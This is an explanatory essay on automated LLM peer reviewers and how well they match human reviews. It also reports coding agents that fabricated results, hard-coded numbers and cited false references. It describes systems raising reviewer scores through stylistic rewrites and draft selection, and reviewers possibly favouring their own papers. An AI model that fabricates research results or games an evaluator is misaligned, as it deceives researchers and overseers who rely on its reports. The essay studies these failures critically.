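Expert review is slow and expensive, which makes it attractive to use a model instead. An automated reviewer is a language-model system that reads a paper and writes a peer review with scores and comments. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference ran one on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. Authors and committee members who answered surveys found its reviews useful and preferred them to the human reviews on some points, such as technical accuracy. Replacing the human reviewers would be a bigger step, because nobody would be in a position to notice the model's mistakes.

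### How an automated reviewer works

Yamada and colleagues built a typical one for The AI Scientist, using OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025:

1. A program extracts the text from the paper's PDF.
2. The model reads the text along with the NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers. It lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, and recommends acceptance or rejection.
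3. It repeats this until there are five reviews, which differ because the model's output is partly random.
4. The same model then acts as area chair and combines the five reviews into one decision.

The reviewer sees no code or logs. It doesn't search the literature either, so it can judge novelty only from what the model remembers.

An overall score of 6 from a model means little until someone has compared the model's scores with real decisions. ICLR publishes its decisions on rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so developers can run a reviewer on old submissions and adjust it until it agrees with the committees as often as possible. The wording of the prompt matters a great deal here. Yamada and colleagues tried adding an instruction about what to do when uncertain:

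| Instruction when uncertain | Share of accepted papers it accepted | Share of rejected papers it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 45% |
| Accept | 100% | 88% |
| Reject | 59% | 18% |

The first and third versions distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones about equally well, but they made different mistakes. An "accept" from an automated reviewer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where its developers set the threshold. More detailed instructions don't always help. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) cites evidence that official conference guidelines can bring a model closer to human judgements, while a rigid scoring rubric may move it further away.

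### Agreement with human decisions

The argument for The AI Scientist's reviewer is that it predicts a conference's decisions about as well as a second human committee would. The figures for human reviewers come from the NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers. One committee's decisions are treated as correct and the other's as predictions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

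| | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers it accepted | 83% | 83% | 48% |
| Rejected papers it accepted | 45% | 52% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| F1 score | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The model's balanced accuracy was only slightly lower on the 2025 decisions, which it can't have memorized because its training data ended before they were made.

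The automated reviewer was much more lenient than the human committee, though. At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, a reviewer with these error rates would accept about 62%, and most of those would be papers the conference had rejected. Its higher F1 score is also mostly due to the mix of papers it was tested on. About 44% of the papers in the 2025 test had been accepted, compared with 27% in the NeurIPS experiment, and F1 rises with that share. With the NeurIPS mix, the automated reviewer would score about 0.51, barely above the human score of 0.49.

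The language model reviewer matches a second committee on balanced accuracy, but that standard is easy to meet because two committees often disagree. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the papers came from different conferences.

They also used the reviewer to compare the models that can run The AI Scientist, and papers from newer models scored higher on average. Each model's average is based on only three or six papers. Because the reviewer reads only the text, its scores also can't show whether the newer models did better research or only described it better.

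### The workshop test

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organizers' consent. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two fell below it. The organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as planned from the start.

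The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three average papers. People had also picked the system's most promising work at each stage. The team itself judged one paper good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

The test provides little evidence of how well the automated reviewer works. With its usual prompt, which sets the standard of a top conference, the reviewer rejected all three papers. After the team recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had liked. Picking one of the three at random would have given the same result a third of the time.

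### Why agreement on human papers may not carry over

An automated reviewer can predict decisions on human-written papers by relying on signs of careful work, such as error bars and a full set of ablations. These signs are useful for human-written papers because a person who reports results from five seeds has usually run all five, but a language model can report the same results without running anything.

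Tests on human papers are also unlikely to expose this weakness. A reviewer that can't detect invented results might recommend 60% of papers, whether or not their results are real. In a test where 2% of the papers have invented results, 2% of the papers it recommends would too, and its accuracy would hardly suffer. If the same reviewer were given papers from a system that invents results 70% of the time, 70% of the papers it recommends would have invented results.

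The decisions used for calibration have a similar limitation, since conference reviewers mostly judge the manuscript too. A model that reproduced their decisions perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes they made because they didn't check the logs.

### ResearchArena: papers that look like human submissions

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on 117 machine-written papers. The team's platform, ResearchArena, gives a general coding agent a topic, short guidelines and a computer, and leaves the rest to the agent. Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, at an average cost of about $9 per paper.

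The first evaluation used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that reads only the manuscript and scores it on ICLR's scale. Zhang and colleagues also gave it 102 papers from FARS and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025. The tool doesn't issue decisions, so they read its reviews and labeled each one as favoring acceptance or not.

| Papers | Number | Average score | Reviews favoring acceptance |
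|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, accepted | 100 | 5.59 | 76% |
| ICLR, rejected | 100 | 5.34 | 52% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41% |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5% |

The reviewing tool gave Claude Code's papers about the same score as the average human submission (5.42 after weighting for ICLR's acceptance rate). But its written reviews were less favorable to them than even to the rejected human papers, so its scores and comments support different conclusions. The scores may also be too generous, since the experts in the FARS study gave that system's papers an average of only 3.23.

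The score is a poor measure of quality even for papers written by people. Accepted papers scored on average 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in the human reviewers' scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

The comparison with 1.52 is a little unfair to the tool, because the conference based its decisions partly on those same human scores. A second committee is a better comparison. The tool's reviews favored 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones, a balanced accuracy of 62%. The second NeurIPS committee reached 66%, but with 200 papers the difference could be chance. So an automated reviewer can be nearly as consistent as humans on human-written papers and still be unable to judge whether a machine-written paper is good.

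### Reviews with access to the artifacts

In the second evaluation, each of the three agents reviewed all 117 papers, including its own, and could read the code, logs and results. The agents were instructed to look up references and compare every number in the tables with the result files. Fabricated references or mismatched numbers were grounds for rejection. Two of the researchers then inspected each paper and its files together.

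| Author | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with artifacts | Paper and artifacts disagree | Fabricated or incorrect references | Underpowered experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The last three columns come from the human inspection and show shares of each agent's papers. Codex had few mismatches partly because it attempted less, and it often presented its papers as pilot studies. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, spent the least time on them and sometimes wrote the results directly into the code.

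Reading the artifacts greatly changed the scores of some papers. The manuscript-only tool gave a Kimi Code paper on privacy and model compression 5.30, close to the human average. All three agents, which read the artifacts, gave it a 0, a score the guidelines reserve for fabricated or trivial work.

But the agents also missed problems in the files. The human inspection found that a Claude Code paper on compilers claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, while its files supported only 20. The paper's average score with artifacts was 5.33, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher. The inspection also found that another paper with the same score closely resembled an earlier study that it didn't cite.

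Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers meets the standard of a top venue. They had read the automated reviews before judging, knew that every paper was machine-written, and included no human papers for comparison. The mismatches are easy to verify from the files, but the judgement about the standard needs confirmation from reviewers who do not know whether a person or a machine wrote each paper.

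### Reviewers that were also authors

The fall in scores can't be credited to the artifacts alone, because the reviewers and their instructions changed too. The choice of reviewer had a larger effect than the fall itself:

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

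If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, scores would have been higher with the artifacts than without them. A cleaner test would give one reviewer the same papers with and without the artifacts, as Luo and colleagues did when they measured how much logs and code help to find faults.

The reviewing agents had a conflict of interest because they scored their own papers. Zhang and colleagues found that differences in strictness mattered more than self-favoring, and Kimi Code ranked its own papers last. Self-favoring is harder to rule out for Codex, which scored its own papers a full point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers scored Claude Code's about half a point above Codex's. Codex may have favored its own style of work, or it may have been right, since Claude Code's papers had six times as many mismatches and reviewers were instructed to reject papers for them. Removing the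 self-reviews wouldn't settle this, because each agent's papers would then lose a different reviewer, and the reviewers differ in strictness.

### Forty-five scientists compare the reviews

Scores and decisions don't show whether the criticisms in a review are any good. To assess the criticisms themselves, Kim and colleagues took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, along with their published peer reviews. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts with access to any supplementary files and code. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, how significant it was if correct, and whether it came with enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

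| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 clearly beat the best human, while the other two models were level with the best and ahead of the worst. These models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

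The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the average human review contained nearly nine. A reviewer limited to five points will probably leave out the trivial ones, which raises the average quality of the rest. Over the whole study, the best human reviewers received about twice as many fully good ratings as GPT-5.2 (544 against 259). The limit may not explain the result, however. On a benchmark the team built from the same material, raising GPT-5.4's limit from five to 15 criticisms left the share of good ones at about 95%, although a model graded them.

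The format may also have helped the models. They had to support each criticism with quotations, which would have raised their scores for evidence and probably let the scientists tell which reviews were automated. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

The scientists' comments suggest where models do better than people. The scientists praised the models most often for checking statistics and methods, and next most often for reading the submitted code. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code and found that the paper didn't make clear which version of the method the researchers had used. The scientist who rated this criticism rarely reads code when reviewing, because it takes too long.

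The most common complaint was that the models lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything needed to repeat its analysis, but physicists at CERN usually keep such material within the collaboration. The models also made unreasonable demands and claimed that information was missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air quality had ignored a known bias in climate models, though the paper devoted an equation and several lines to correcting it.

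Adding models improves a review panel less than adding people. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another. Two models made the same point in 21% of these pairs, and two humans in about 3%. Part of this gap comes from list length, since two short lists of major points overlap more easily than two long ones. Three models together criticized 83% of the parts of a paper that a human reviewer criticized, but made only 46% of the reviewer's specific criticisms. About a quarter of the models' points appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. These results support adding a model to a human panel more than using a panel of models.

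People wrote all 82 papers, and the journals eventually published them. The study therefore doesn't test whether a model would recognize a worthless paper or an experiment that never took place.

### When reviewers disagree about machine-written papers

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) directly compares automated and human reviews of machine-written papers, but on a small scale. Six research systems, running mostly on GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote papers on the subjects of eight prize-winning ICML papers. Three automated reviewers from a conference for AI scientists accepted ten of the 37 manuscripts they assessed. Three human experts then reviewed each of the ten, and every system's average rating fell between borderline reject and reject.

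The human and automated ratings had a correlation of 0.77 for soundness, 0.84 for the significance of the contribution, and only 0.29 for the overall rating. With ten papers, the true overall correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the low figure is weak evidence by itself. The experts never saw the 27 papers that the automated reviewers had rejected, so nobody knows how many of those they would have liked.

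The human reviewers may have missed fabrications too. One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments. Yet experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest share for any system with an accepted paper, and rated its papers slightly higher than the rest.

Automated reviewers also disagree with each other. Fujimura had two newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, write two reviews of each of the five papers from the evaluation runs. On ICLR's 10-point scale, Gemini's scores averaged 5.4 and Muse Wonder's 4.1. Gemini rated every paper good enough for a workshop, while Muse Wonder did so in only three of its ten reviews and rated the rest borderline. They differed most on a paper about weather forecasts. Gemini recommended accepting it after minor revision, while one Muse Wonder review recommended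 major revision and the other recommended rejection.

Two reviews of the same paper by the same model differed by only about half a point on average. Repeating a review therefore makes the score look more certain than it is, because the repeats share the model's leniency or strictness. The same applies to The AI Scientist's reviewer, which combines five reviews from one model. Gemini and Muse Wonder both gave the papers high marks for correctness and low marks for novelty, generality and clarity. Nobody has calibrated either model against human decisions on such papers, so we cannot tell which one is appropriately strict.

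### Optimizing against the reviewer

An automated reviewer becomes less informative once a research system can consult it while writing. Suppose a system produces ten equally good drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If repeated scores vary as much as they did in Fujimura's test, the chosen draft will score about 0.7 points above the average draft by chance. That is nearly three times the gap between the Stanford tool's scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers.

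A system can raise its scores by learning what the reviewer likes. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that an automated rewrite raised the scores from AI reviewers in a test on 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions. The changes were mostly stylistic and included no new experiments. BadScientist, an adversarial study that Liu and colleagues cite, found that automated reviewers often gave passing scores to fabricated papers, sometimes after noting integrity concerns.

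ResearchArena shows that a model's scores can mislead even without any intent to deceive. Its agents scored their own work at each stage and revised it if the score was too low. Kimi Code's scores for its own experiments rose in 91% of these revisions, by an average of 2.2 points. Yet the human inspection found that 77% of its finished papers disagreed with their artifacts. The revisions may have improved the work in some ways, but the higher scores were not evidence that the results were real.

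A reviewer inside the writing loop can still make a paper better. In Fujimura's runs, the reviewing agent raised 40 problems in the first drafts. The research agent fully or partly accepted all of them, and withdrew one paper's main positive claim. But a review that has shaped a paper can't be independent evidence of its quality, so Fujimura used models from two other families for the final evaluation. If developers use the final evaluator's scores to choose between versions of their system, that evaluator becomes part of the loop too.

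Liu and colleagues use game theory to show how the same process could affect a whole research community. In their model, authors either write for acceptance or do riskier exploratory work, and reviewers either rely on cheap signals of quality or check carefully. If *y* is the share of reviews that rely on cheap signals and *x* is the share of authors who write for acceptance, then:

author's gain from writing for acceptance = α + βy

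reviewer's gain from relying on cheap signals = γ + κx

Suppose α = −2, β = 5, γ = −3 and κ = 5. Writing for acceptance is the better choice for authors once more than 40% of reviews rely on low-effort signals, and relying on those signals is the better choice for reviewers once more than 60% of authors write for acceptance. If both shares are above these thresholds, they push each other towards 100%, and if both are below, they push each other towards zero. The same rules can therefore sustain either careful review or a cycle in which authors and reviewers do well while the accepted papers become less valuable.

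Machine-written papers could push a community into the second state by making it easier to write for acceptance and by giving reviewers more to read. A temporary program of careful audits could move the community back, but only if the program lasts until careful work becomes the better choice again. The model doesn't predict that any real conference will go this way, because Liu and colleagues chose illustrative parameter values instead of estimating them from data.
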